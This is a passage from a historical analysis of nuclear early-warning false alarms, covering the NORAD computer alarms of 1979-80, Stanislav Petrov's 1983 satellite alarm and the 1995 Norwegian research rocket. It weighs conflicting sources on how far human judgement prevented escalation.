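- the numbers on the displays did not develop in any order that a real attack would follow
- different command posts were receiving very different reports.

Only the first of these would have helped in November, when a coherent false attack appeared at several command posts. The June fault was easier to recognise because it produced nonsense.

Brzezinski (1980) sent Brown a fact sheet that Carter had read two days after the alarm. It records that the crew of the emergency command post at Andrews still taxied into position for take-off, where the senior watch officer at the Pentagon told them to hold. The Pacific Command's equivalent, known as Blue Eagle, did take off. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer had called the threat assessment conference to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat.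 But such a conference also required the Pacific Command to prepare its aircraft for take-off. Blue Eagle took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours.

NORAD then tried to find the fault by running its computers in the same arrangement as on 3 June. At 3.38 p.m. on 6 June the error recurred, and the displays again showed incoming missiles. Programmers had installed a change to catch the error, but it did not work. Strategic Air Command's crews started their engines again. The officers dealt with the rest of the alarm more quickly. They held a missile display conference within two minutes, NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the data, and the bomber alert ended after 17 minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) adds that the emergency command post did not move this time.

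### Brzezinski's 3 a.m. call

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the 1996 memoir *From the Shadows*, quoted by the National Security Archive. Its author, Robert Gates, worked on the White House national security staff and later became defence secretary. At three in the morning, William Odom, the military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, woke Brzezinski with a report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked him to call again once he had confirmed the launch and the targets, and to check that Strategic Air Command was launching its planes. Odom called back and reported 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski had not woken his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before he planned to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

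Gates blamed military exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, and the Archive gave that date in 2012. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980, and much of the story fits June better. The Pentagon's display began showing missiles at about 2.38 a.m. that night, and the conference ended just before three. The numbers on the displays jumped from about 200 to about 2,000, much as in Gates's account. Three calls also fit more easily into the half-hour alarm in June than into the November one, which officers rejected in under six minutes. Odom was certainly on the telephone on 3 June, because the 2020 release quotes his comment on the conference call: "I monitored the call last night – eerie".

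The November date also has some support. A White House memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian shows that Gates drafted one version of the American reply to the Soviet leadership's complaint about that month's alarm. He was therefore in a good position to know about a call at that time, though he wrote the memoir many years later.

A third alarm may have added to the confusion. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski about a call he had received at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. A west-coast radar had reported with high confidence that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Gates's story most likely combines the night of 3 June with the cause of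 the November alarm, but the evidence does not prove it.

Whatever the date of the incident, Brzezinski seems to have taken the warning seriously. Gates wrote that Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. He delayed because he wanted confirmation and a list of targets, and the delay gave Odom time to learn that the warning was false.

### Repairs and new instructions

NORAD switched to a backup computer after 6 June and then made several lasting changes. It gave the routine test message a different format, so a faulty digit could no longer turn it into a report of an attack. It added a display of what it was sending to the other posts, an alarm for any outgoing message containing a missile count, and an error-checking code to detect corrupted messages. The command posts also kept special telephone circuits open all the time, so officers could tell one another at once that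 a display was wrong.

A separate test facility was already being set up because of the November alarm. NORAD's staff had requested an isolated test computer before that alarm, but the request had failed for lack of funds. In his March letter, Hartinger listed a facility away from Cheyenne Mountain among the major remaining tasks. By 5 June, according to the fact sheet Brzezinski sent to Brown, testing was being moved to a separate computer system. Approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two months, and the new facility began work on 29 September 1980.

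Officers' instructions also changed. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had sent crews to their aircraft even though NORAD had told his command post that it saw no launches. The duty officer now usually had to check the direct sensor data first. The Joint Chiefs went further in orders of 12 and 27 June, which barred commanders from raising the readiness of their forces or moving them on computer-generated threat data unless the sensors directly confirmed the threat. The orders appear in a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive.

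In a real attack, the new rules could delay the crews by a few minutes if the direct data arrived late or the links had failed. The Joint Chiefs evidently thought this delay was worth accepting after two false alerts in four days.

The cause of the June alarms was better established than that of the November one. Investigators concluded that the 46-cent chip was responsible, but Brown then told Carter in July that NORAD had been "unable to get the suspected circuit to fail again under tests". Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

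### How far people could be relied on

After the November alarm, Brown told Carter that the warning system's machinery, procedures and staff were all fundamentally sound, and that its design let human judgement override computer mistakes. In his June memorandum he called the situation "very serious" and said the new failures had further weakened his trust in the computers, but he still believed the human safeguards had worked well. Later that month, according to the National Security Archive, he wrote that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" because of a false warning.

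Hart and Goldwater largely agreed. They wrote that the United States had come nowhere near launching a nuclear war in June, because people had recognised the machines' error. But they also noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come just before it. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a genuine one. Officers who learn to distrust their displays are less likely to start a war by mistake, but they may be slower to believe a true warning.

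In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), as summarised by the National Security Archive, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan treated the alarms as "normal accidents", failures to be expected from time to time in any system with so many interacting parts. He argued that officials blamed a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape because that spared them from examining how they had designed the command system, which they had persuaded themselves was foolproof. He also pointed out that if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if political tension had been high, nervous officials might have launched the bombers or done something worse.

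The March incidents support Sagan's point about learning. NORAD had responded to the November alarm with a rule about coordinating tests, but test data still entered the live system within four months. His point about circumstances can't be tested, but Brown's argument doesn't account for them. People caught all of these errors while the sensors were working properly and there were no Soviet missiles in the air to confuse them. This is good evidence of how officers handle a false alarm in calm conditions, but much weaker evidence of how they would handle one in a crisis, when they would have more reason to expect an attack.

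Bruce Blair argued that the launch-under-attack option weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that a Soviet nuclear attack was in progress or had already happened. The Minuteman version of that option had existed for two days when the radar alarm woke Odom, and the simulated attack came the following month. Blair also reported that warning failures continued after 1980, though they no longer set off alerts.

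Odom had reached a similar view inside the White House. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* (June 1980), he urged Brzezinski to have an outside commission investigate. He argued that the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Air Command could not be left to review the problem alone. He compared the American war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which assumed a short war and could not be reversed once started. He wanted forces and a chain of command that could survive a very large attack, so that the president could respond at a time of his own choosing and "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". On this argument, better computers and better-trained officers would help, but false alarms would remain dangerous as long as the president might have to act on them within minutes.

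### Brezhnev's complaint

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a secret message on 14 November 1979. He called the false alarm "fraught with a tremendous danger" and wrote that there should be "no errors in such matters". He was particularly worried about press reports that America's top leaders had not been told of the warning. Pentagon officials had given reporters that impression by describing the alarm as too minor to bring to senior officials' attention. They had meant this as reassurance, but it suggested to Moscow that American forces might react without their leaders' knowledge.

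Carter's officials argued for weeks about how to reply to Brezhnev's complaint. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought it had some merit. He wrote that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he was disturbed by how complacently people handled them. The Pentagon wanted a tougher answer. Some officials suspected a propaganda campaign, since NATO was due to decide the next month on new nuclear missiles in Europe. The reply, sent on 4 December, called the complaint "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviet government responded that it had expressed a "profound and natural concern" and had not wanted a polemic.

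Neither government offered the other a way to check what was happening during an alarm, so one side's precautions could look to the other like preparations for an attack. If Soviet officers had seen American fighters and command aircraft taking off for no apparent reason, they might have raised the readiness of their own forces. American officers, with a missile warning already on their screens, could then have taken the Soviet movements as confirmation. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence detected the November alert before newspapers reported it.

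After the June alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether a "chain reaction" of this kind was possible. An unnamed defence official would not rule it out and said of the Soviet side, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

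## Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning satellite system reported one US missile launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command at the Serpukhov-15 control centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false. During the NORAD alarms, officers had checked the false displays against working satellites and radars, but Petrov could not do this because the satellite system itself was at fault and it was too early for Soviet radars to have detected a real attack.

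### How Oko looked for missiles

The satellite system, Oko (Russian for "eye"), monitored the American ICBM fields. Its satellites looked at the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would appear against the dark background of space. American warning satellites instead look down at the Earth, where sunlit clouds and snow can resemble a burning rocket motor.

*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes the unusual orbit this view required. Each satellite followed a long ellipse, from about 600 km above the Earth to about 39,700 km, and completed it twice a day. Once a day, near the top of the ellipse, it saw the American missile fields at a grazing angle. The angle was shallow enough only while the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the point where a Minuteman's motor would burn out. Each satellite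 could therefore watch the fields for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage needed at least four satellites. The designers planned for nine, partly so that several could watch the same fields at once, making it less likely that sunlight would blind them all. Seven were working by mid-1982.

The grazing view also weakened reflected sunlight. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) says the detectors probably admitted only a narrow band of infrared light, at either 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. Hot gases in rocket exhaust shine strongly at these wavelengths. The same gases in cold air absorb sunlight there, so the Earth looks fairly dark. At a grazing angle, light reflected from low clouds or snow crossed more of the lower atmosphere, which absorbed more of it.

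The air also hid missiles until they reached a height of 10 to 15 km in the shorter band, or 30 to 40 km in the longer one. The designers gave up detecting missiles during roughly the first minute of flight in return for fewer false alarms.

### How sunlight could look like five launches

This protection worked only if the reflected light was weak and had to pass through thick air. Forden and colleagues think neither was true on the night of the alarm. In their reconstruction, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was almost at the top of its orbit and lined up with the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American ICBM field. Scattered clouds high over Malmstrom would have been above much of the air that normally absorbed the light.

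Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, so only a little reaches any one satellite. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that the clouds acted like mirrors. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) shows how bright such reflections can be in a 2006 image from an American satellite. As different clouds over Montana caught the light, the Soviet system would have registered one launch after another.

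The computer should still have rejected these bright spots of reflected sunlight, but it identified them as missiles. Podvig's history attributes the alarm to software that could not properly handle reflections of the sun, and RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, also reports that the filtering program failed.

The cloud explanation is a best guess, because Forden and colleagues could work out where the satellite and the sun were but had to infer the clouds. They found some support in the Oko satellite that the Soviet Union stationed over the Atlantic in 1984, in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. It gave the system a second angle on the missile fields, so that a reflection that caused a false alarm on one satellite would not cause one on the other. But according to Podvig, Soviet officials had registered that position for a warning satellite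 in 1981, so the idea was older than the alarm. The extra satellite also kept the system working when others failed, which would have been reason enough to launch it.

### Petrov's shift

According to *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2011), a history of the end of the Cold War arms race, Petrov took over the command post at seven in the evening for a twelve-hour shift. Hoffman dates the start of the shift to 26 September, but most accounts put the alarm in the early hours of the 26th, so the shift probably began on the 25th.

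Petrov was 44 and more of an engineer than a soldier. As deputy chief of the department for combat algorithms, he normally worked in a nearby building, analysing faults and refining the software. Twice a month he took a shift as commander to keep up with how the system behaved in use. He therefore knew its weaknesses better than most duty officers would have.

Oko had many weaknesses. It had entered full service only in 1982. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven had worked for more than 100 days. The early satellites carried an explosive charge that destroyed them if they lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 had blown up this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983.

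The computer at Serpukhov-15 usually examined 15 or 20 objects from each satellite, compared them with the known characteristics of a rocket flare and discarded any that did not match. That night, the satellite on watch was supplying more than 30, which Petrov attributed to its high sensitivity. Hoffman writes that dusk over the missile fields often confused the system, but the alarm came soon after midnight in Moscow, when it was early afternoon in Montana, so dusk was probably not the cause. Hoffman also calls the satellite No. 5, while Forden and colleagues identify it as Cosmos 1382, which Podvig's launch list puts in orbital position 7. Either the operators numbered the satellites differently or Forden and colleagues picked the wrong one.

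*The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) summarises Hoffman's account of the alarm. A siren sounded, and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH" in red. The system rated the warning highly reliable. It then reported more launches, and the message changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". Petrov's team began to panic.

Petrov remembered the rating as "highest" when he described the night thirty years later in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. He said he was unable to move for a few seconds. No rule fixed how long he could think before reporting, but he knew that every second of delay left the leaders less time. The people who watched for missiles by other means told him they had seen none. The BBC calls them satellite radar operators, but they were probably the specialists who watched images from the satellites' optical telescopes. Under the rules, they were a support service, and he had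 to base his decision on the computer's data.

### Why he thought the alarm was false

Petrov's best-known reason for judging the alarm false was the small number of missiles. He had been trained to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, and he told interviewers that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles".

The small number of missiles was strong evidence of a false alarm if Petrov's training was right. Suppose one real attack in 100 would begin with five missiles or fewer, while half of all false alarms would show that few. Seeing only five would then divide the odds of a real attack by 50. In the earlier crisis example, an alarm from one kind of sensor had a 4 per cent chance of being real. Seeing only five missiles would reduce that chance to less than 0.1 per cent.

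The same reasoning would have misled Petrov if the clouds had produced a larger number. Nothing about sunlight on clouds limited the count to five, so his best argument depended partly on luck. Forden, one of the three researchers behind the cloud explanation, suggests in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that a report of hundreds of launches might have led the Soviet Union to fire by mistake.

Petrov also distrusted the warning because it was so clear. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer confirmed it, and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all under the conditions that night. Someone who maintained the software would have this kind of doubt, which may explain why he did not simply accept the rating.

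The lack of confirmation from other sensors was weaker evidence. The telescope images were so dim that operators had to sit in a darkened room for two hours before they could use them. Missiles took about 30 minutes to arrive, and Soviet radars would have given at most about 15 minutes' warning, so they would have shown nothing for about the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Only after that did the lack of radar detections become good evidence of a false alarm. Petrov said he knew he had been right when 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened.

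These reasons did not make him certain. He told the BBC that he thought the odds were 50-50, and he told RFE/RL that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". Even odds are far below the 95 per cent required for a launch in the earlier example, but Petrov was deciding what to tell his superiors, not whether to launch. He reported a malfunction without being sure of it. If the attack had been real, his superiors could have lost several minutes because of that report. It would have been more exact to say that he doubted the alarm but could not rule it out, though it is hard to say what they would have done with that.

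### The alarm he is said to have held back

In the best-known version of the story, Petrov kept the warning to himself. Kimball writes that he refused to pass it to Moscow, as does Forden in an account for the American broadcaster PBS. The BBC article first says he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, but later says he telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters to report a malfunction.

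The telephone call fits the other evidence better. Podvig told Korducki that any launch alert went automatically to the higher command centres. Forden and colleagues were more cautious, writing in 2000 that the warnings might have gone straight to the General Staff. They noted that, by Petrov's account, officers there seem to have been calling him for more information. The officers probably would not have called unless they already knew about the alarm.

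Petrov therefore probably could not have kept the alarm from his superiors. He was the officer closest to the data, and he told them he judged the alarm to be false. This took some courage, because the designers were proud that a computer rather than a person assessed the signals, and he was saying the computer was wrong.

### Whether he prevented a war

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) credits Petrov with averting a nuclear war, as do many other accounts. Podvig thinks this is wrong, although he admires what Petrov did. His argument has three steps:

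1. Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their territory, not to launch on a satellite alarm.
2. Officers at any of the three or more levels of command above Petrov could have recognised the alarm as false, even if he had confirmed it.
3. If everyone had believed the alarm, the most drastic likely result was the preliminary command, which would not have launched anything.

"Nobody would've pressed the button", he told Korducki. Podvig's earlier history of the warning system supports him on one point. The system's main task was to detect an attack large enough to threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate, and planners did not require it to catch isolated launches. Five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet force, so even leaders who believed the report would have had little to gain by firing before the missiles landed.

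The argument depends most on its first step. Blair (2014) disputes that step, writing that the Soviet Union had adopted an "accident-prone" policy of launch on warning. If he is right, a confirmed alarm could have been much more dangerous. Podvig himself reports that the warning system's 1972 design was meant to give commanders what they needed for launch on warning, though he doubts they ever relied on it.

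A plan to wait might also have failed under pressure. Blair cites General Lee Butler, a former commander of the American strategic forces, who said that American policy also assumed the country could absorb a first wave of attacks. But Butler thought that a president in a crisis would have needed far more will to hold back than to fire. He was describing the American system, so this is only indirect evidence about Soviet leaders, but it is a reason not to assume that they would have followed a written plan.

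The alarm came at a tense time. Three weeks earlier, Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. NATO was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe, and Soviet leaders worried that Able Archer, an exercise planned for November, would be cover for an attack. Tom Nichols, a former professor at the US Naval War College, described the year to Korducki as "an ongoing war scare". Some of the events usually listed as part of that scare, including the exercise, happened after Petrov's shift and could not have influenced anyone that night.

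Petrov also believed that his superiors would have accepted a confirmed alarm. He told the BBC that nobody would have said a word against it, and that his colleagues, as professional soldiers, would have reported an attack. He was well placed to judge how the other duty officers would have behaved, but had much less basis for judging the General Staff or the political leaders, whose procedures began several levels above him.

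Leaders who waited for radar would have learned that the alarm was false, but a leader determined to fire before impact would have had to rely on the satellites alone. Podvig and Blair disagree mainly about whether any Soviet leader would have done that when the satellite system had reported only five missiles and had been in service for a year.

Even if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, a launch seems unlikely. A preliminary command is more plausible. It would have removed a physical barrier to launching at a time when Soviet leaders already feared an attack, and American intelligence might have noticed the change. Petrov may have prevented that command, though an officer above him might have done so a few minutes later if he had not.

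### The limits of the evidence

Most of what is known about what happened in the control room comes from Petrov, who kept silent for ten years and then told the story many times. The many books and articles about him therefore rely largely on one witness. They also differ on basic details. Hoffman describes about a dozen specialists on the shift, while the Sun Journal, an American newspaper, reports that 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped to their feet.

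Other sources give Petrov's account some support. The reconstruction by Forden and colleagues uses the satellite's orbit, so it does not depend on Petrov's memory, though it cannot show what he did. A semi-official Russian history also mentions a serious false alarm from the satellites but dates it to July 1983, perhaps by mistake. That alarm reportedly led to a stern conversation between the defence minister and the system's chief designer. However, Forden and colleagues noted in 2000 that some Russians still denied there had been any false alarms.

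Even if Petrov's account is accurate in every detail, it covers only his own post. Nobody can say how much difference he made, because it is still unclear how far up the chain of command the alarm went, how seriously senior officers took it, and whether his call changed their minds or confirmed what they already suspected.

### How Petrov's superiors treated him

According to RFE/RL, Petrov's superiors questioned him intensively, then praised him and promised him a reward that never came. They later reprimanded him over paperwork and moved him to another post. He told the BBC that the reprimand was for mistakes in the logbook, not for his decision. He retired early and afterwards had a nervous breakdown.

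Petrov thought the investigators had wanted a scapegoat. According to Forden and colleagues, he believed they preferred to blame human error rather than admit that the equipment had flaws and had gone into service too soon. His correct judgement also embarrassed the senior officers and scientists responsible for the system by drawing attention to its faults. That would have done little to encourage other duty officers to contradict the computer.

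The story reached the press after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Petrov received several international awards. In May 2007 he visited a preserved Minuteman site in the United States, one of the places the Soviet satellites had been built to monitor. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* gives the date of his death as 19 May 2017, though it became public only months later.

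## The Norwegian research rocket of January 1995

Shortly before sunrise on 25 January 1995, Russian early-warning radar detected a rocket rising from the coast of northern Norway. American and Norwegian scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, but on radar it resembled a Trident, the nuclear missile that American submarines carry. Unlike the missiles reported in the NORAD and Serpukhov-15 alarms, this rocket was real and the radar tracked it correctly, so the Russians had to work out what it was.

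Accounts differ on what went wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* calls the incident a major malfunction of the warning system. Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, says the system worked but its operators misjudged the data. Neither explanation seems quite right. Forden and colleagues think it nearly certain that the radar computers were programmed to raise an alarm at the pattern they detected that morning. The equipment therefore worked as designed, and the operators reported what it showed them. They did not know that Norway had sent Russia notice of the launch five weeks earlier.

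### Why it looked like a Trident

The rocket was launched from Andøya, an island where Norwegian scientists had launched 607 research rockets since 1962. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) reports that the rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was much bigger than its predecessors and about the size of a Trident II missile. It reached a height of 1,453 km, according to EUCOM, the US military's European command.

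The Russian radars could not measure the size of the rocket's stages, as Wright (2015), in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, explains. They measured where each piece was and how fast it was moving, and a computer compared the results with stored data on known missiles. Forden and colleagues reconstructed what happened as the rocket climbed:

1. The first two stages fell away below the radar's horizon, so the radar never detected them.
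2. The third stage also burned out below the horizon, but its momentum carried it into view. It trailed the rest of the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would.
3. The fourth stage reached about the height and speed of a Trident's second stage under power.
4. The rocket threw off its nosecone at about the same height and speed as a Trident.

The last two stages of the research rocket thus looked like the first two stages of a Trident. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) adds that one of President Boris Yeltsin's commanders reportedly mistook the falling stages for extra warheads.

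The rocket could have looked like the start of a war, even though it was alone and flying away from Russia, because its path crossed the route that ICBMs would take from the main Minuteman fields to Moscow. A Trident missile with several warheads could have set off nuclear explosions high above that route, blinding Russian radars so that they could not count the missiles that followed. The Russian military newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda later described this as one way the Americans might begin a massive attack, according to Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), a collection of accounts by a Harvard project on US–Russian relations. Forden and colleagues estimate that Tridents from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after radar first detected them.

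The rocket's destination was also unclear at first. Anatoly Sokolov, a general in the warning forces, recalled that on a different trajectory it could have flown 3,500 km, which he said was the distance to Moscow. Moscow is actually little more than half that far away, so it would have been well within that range.

### The notice that went astray

On 21 December 1994, the Norwegian foreign ministry wrote to neighbouring countries, including Russia, about a rocket launch planned between 15 January and 10 February. According to Chatham House, the letter gave the launch site and the coordinates of the areas where parts of the rocket were expected to land. It gave no exact time because the launch depended on the weather. A 1988 US-Soviet agreement required notice of ballistic missile launches but did not cover scientific rockets.

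Nobody has established where the letter went missing. Chatham House reports one version in which a mistake at the Russian foreign ministry kept it from the General Staff and the rest of the military. US senator Pat Roberts said it "got lost in the mail". The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, thinks it disappeared somewhere in the Russian bureaucracy. A mistake inside the Russian government seems more likely than a postal one, because Krasnaya Zvezda accepted in 2014 that Norway's official warning had reached Russia on time.

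General George Joulwan, the commander of American forces in Europe, knew about the launch and that Norway had told Russia. A Russian radar crew with the same information could have compared the track on their screens with the launch site and landing areas in Norway's letter. They could not have ruled out a coincidence, since the letter gave a launch window of nearly four weeks, but a research rocket would have been the obvious explanation.

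### From the radar to the briefcases

Russia has never officially disclosed the details of what happened next, so any reconstruction relies on officers' recollections and outside analysts' work. Accounts differ even on which radar was involved. Chatham House names the station at Olenegorsk in the Russian Arctic, while Krasnaya Zvezda treats the alarm as part of the history of the station at Pechora. Both stations may have tracked the rocket.

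The radar operators reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. Nikolay Devyanin, an expert on the warning system, said the duty officers had no time to ask for advice and followed the instructions they had practised in drills. They also did not want to be blamed for another intrusion like that of Matthias Rust, the German teenager who flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences in 1987 and landed at Red Square.

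In the Federation of American Scientists' account, the report went to a duty general, who decided to send it to the highest level. He may have feared that even one missile could disrupt Russia's command system. The alert then passed through Kazbek, the electronic command network, to three briefcases known as Chegets, which belonged to Yeltsin, Defence Minister Pavel Grachev and Chief of the General Staff Mikhail Kolesnikov. The three men held an emergency conference and followed the rocket on their screens.

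A Cheget displays warning data and lets its holder give permission to launch, but it cannot fire a missile. Bruce Blair said in *bruce blair*, an interview with the American documentary series Frontline, that the permission goes to the General Staff, which holds the launch codes.

Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, described a more automatic process. He wrote in 1997 that computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and that the system then activated itself all the way up to Yeltsin's briefcase. If he is right, nobody had to decide that the rocket was serious enough to alert the president, so the activated briefcases are weaker evidence that the officers were alarmed.

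Accounts of what the nuclear forces did vary even more. Frontline's *a close call* describes submarine commanders at combat readiness and officers waiting four minutes for a launch order. Blair also believed that the strategic forces had received orders to increase their readiness. But he pointed out that they had not moved mobile missiles out of their garages or loaded warheads onto bombers, which he would have expected if the leadership had believed the attack was real. Sokov wrote that the alert reportedly did not reach the launch crews at missile bases. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that there had been "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert". The evidence therefore supports a limited alert at most.

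### How long the alarm lasted

The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Russians recognised their mistake after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision. Blair also told Frontline that the deadline was ten minutes and that the confusion had lasted for perhaps as many as eight. The Federation lists his work among its sources, so both accounts probably rest on the same estimate. Forden and colleagues, and separately Wright, say the alarm lasted about ten minutes. The newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, citing people who were present, said it lasted half an hour.

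Officers probably decided that the rocket was harmless eight minutes after the alarm. Forden and colleagues place that decision near the top of the rocket's flight. Frontline's *a close call* instead reports that the rocket fell into the sea at eight minutes, which could be true only if the alarm had sounded when the rocket was already on its way down. An object takes about 11 minutes to fall from 1,453 km, and the rocket needed at least as long to climb there. *Lessons from Andøya* (Trainor, 2016) also describes a flight of about 20 minutes.

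Officers could reach that conclusion before the rocket landed because, once its last motor had burned out, a few radar measurements were enough to calculate where it would come down. An officer at the radar station told the newspaper Izvestia in 1997 that the rocket had been heading for Spitsbergen, an Arctic island north of Norway, so there had been no need for "extraordinary actions". It landed near there, more than 1,000 km from Russia.

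### What Yeltsin said and what others added

Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his "black" suitcase for the first time. He said he had immediately contacted the defence minister and the generals he needed, and that "we tracked the path of this rocket from beginning to end". That cannot be literally true, because the alert must have taken some minutes to reach him. In the statement that Russia Matters quotes, he did not say that anyone had advised him to launch or that he had considered launching.

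Later writers made the story more dramatic. Joseph Cirincione, an American nuclear-policy analyst, wrote in 2013 that Yeltsin had only a few minutes to decide whether to fire, and that "we believe" senior officers had told him he had to launch. According to HISTORY.com's *Russia activates its nuclear command systems for the first time* (2010), Russian commanders thought the missile was minutes from hitting Moscow. Trainor writes that Yeltsin acted on instinct and on his trust in President Clinton. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russian President alerted of a nuclear missile heading toward Russian soil* dates the launch to June and claims that Yeltsin "defied protocol". Nothing in Yeltsin's statement supports these additions. The claim that he defied protocol is especially doubtful, because Russian procedure did not require a president to launch.

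Some accounts also exaggerate how long the alarm stayed secret. The Russian newspaper Kommersant discussed it on 27 January, two days after the launch, but EUCOM and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation write that a week passed before the Russian news reported it.

Pavel Podvig has come to doubt that Yeltsin was involved on the day. In 2000 he and two co-authors published an article that described Yeltsin as directly involved. Five years later, in PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, he still wrote that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command. By 2020 he thought this highly unlikely. He told Russia Matters that the alarm had probably reached the command centre of the early-warning army, and that it was "quite plausible" that the briefcase scene had been staged for Yeltsin the next day.

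Podvig based this view on his knowledge of the command system and on conversations with people who had worked with it. Yeltsin's statement is direct evidence against this view, but Yeltsin had reasons to play up the incident. The many later accounts of him receiving the briefcase within minutes add little evidence if they ultimately rely on his statement. Chatham House also treats the timing of Yeltsin's involvement as unknown.

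### Danger or display

Kommersant suspected a political motive from the start. Russian forces were then fighting in Chechnya, and the newspaper's Veronika Kutsilo wrote that the war had damaged the country's image as a military superpower and that the rocket gave Yeltsin a chance to remind the world of his "half-forgotten" nuclear briefcase. Izvestia later reported that the Strategic Missile Forces were trying to take over the warning system, and that the alarm let its existing commanders show Yeltsin how useful they were. These motives would explain why officials exaggerated the alarm, but they are not evidence that anyone invented it.

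Peter Pry, a former CIA official, took the opposite view in his 1999 book *War Scare*. He called the alarm "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", because no leader had before opened a nuclear briefcase in response to what seemed a real threat. His argument fails if Yeltsin's use of the briefcase was staged. Even if it was genuine, activating the briefcases started a consultation in which the leaders could still decide to do nothing.

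Others saw little danger. Vladimir Dvorkin, who ran a Russian defence ministry research institute, said there had been "none at all". Ashton Carter, a senior Pentagon official in 1995, said in Frontline's *how close did we come?* that the situation was less dangerous than many had inferred, because Russia knew that the United States was not going to attack. The Russian military insisted that its command system had worked as intended by stopping the alarm in time. Podvig rated the danger at 3 out of 10. He saw no way the incident could have led to a launch, since Russia did not plan to respond to a single missile.

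Some also feared that an automatic "dead hand" might have launched Russian missiles without any decision by Russia's leaders. In PONARS Eurasia's *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?*, Sokov found little, if any, hard evidence that such a system existed.

Blair agreed that the political calm had made the alarm less dangerous, but he still thought there had been some risk of a mistaken launch. He argued that the risk could have been very high in a domestic or international crisis. Podvig's case is stronger for January 1995, because a launch would have required Russian leaders to start a nuclear war over one missile in peacetime. It is less useful for judging how they would have read the same radar track during a confrontation with the United States.

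### What people added to the radar data

A computer could have calculated where the rocket would land, since this took no special judgement. But the landing point could not rule out the most worrying possibility, an attack meant to blind Russia's radars, because a missile used for that would not have to land in Russia. According to a 2018 Russian newspaper account, the military told Yeltsin that the missile could not blind the radars because it was not approaching Russian territory. The analysis by Forden and colleagues contradicts this, since the rocket was flying away from Russia along a path that suited a blinding attack.

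The satellites provided better evidence. According to Chatham House, two of them were covering the American missile fields at the time and detected no ICBM launches. Blinding the radars would have made little sense without other missiles on the way. But the satellites did not cover the oceans, so they could not rule out more Tridents. Forden and colleagues suggest this may be why the Russians kept following the rocket for about ten minutes. Meanwhile, they had to weigh what looked like a Trident against the lack of ICBM launches and of any crisis that might explain an attack. Wright reports that Russian military leaders doubted that it was an attack because relations with the United States were good.

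The duty officers at the radar had less freedom than Petrov to use their judgement. He had told his superiors that his alarm was false, but they had instructions to report what they saw, and fear of blame gave them another reason to do so. Officials higher up made the decision that mattered, which was to wait. If Podvig is right that Russia planned to wait for detonations, waiting was normal and required no great restraint, but if Blair is right about the ten-minute deadline, Russia's leaders were letting most of their time to respond run out. In both cases, the rocket's path could show that it was harmless only because nobody had already acted on the computer's classification.

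The doubt about Yeltsin's role also weakens the risk estimate by Barrett and colleagues, whose figure for calm periods relied on this one alarm. If the alarm never reached Yeltsin, they had no evidence of how leaders respond to false alarms in calm periods.

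## What the human check consists of, and how it fails

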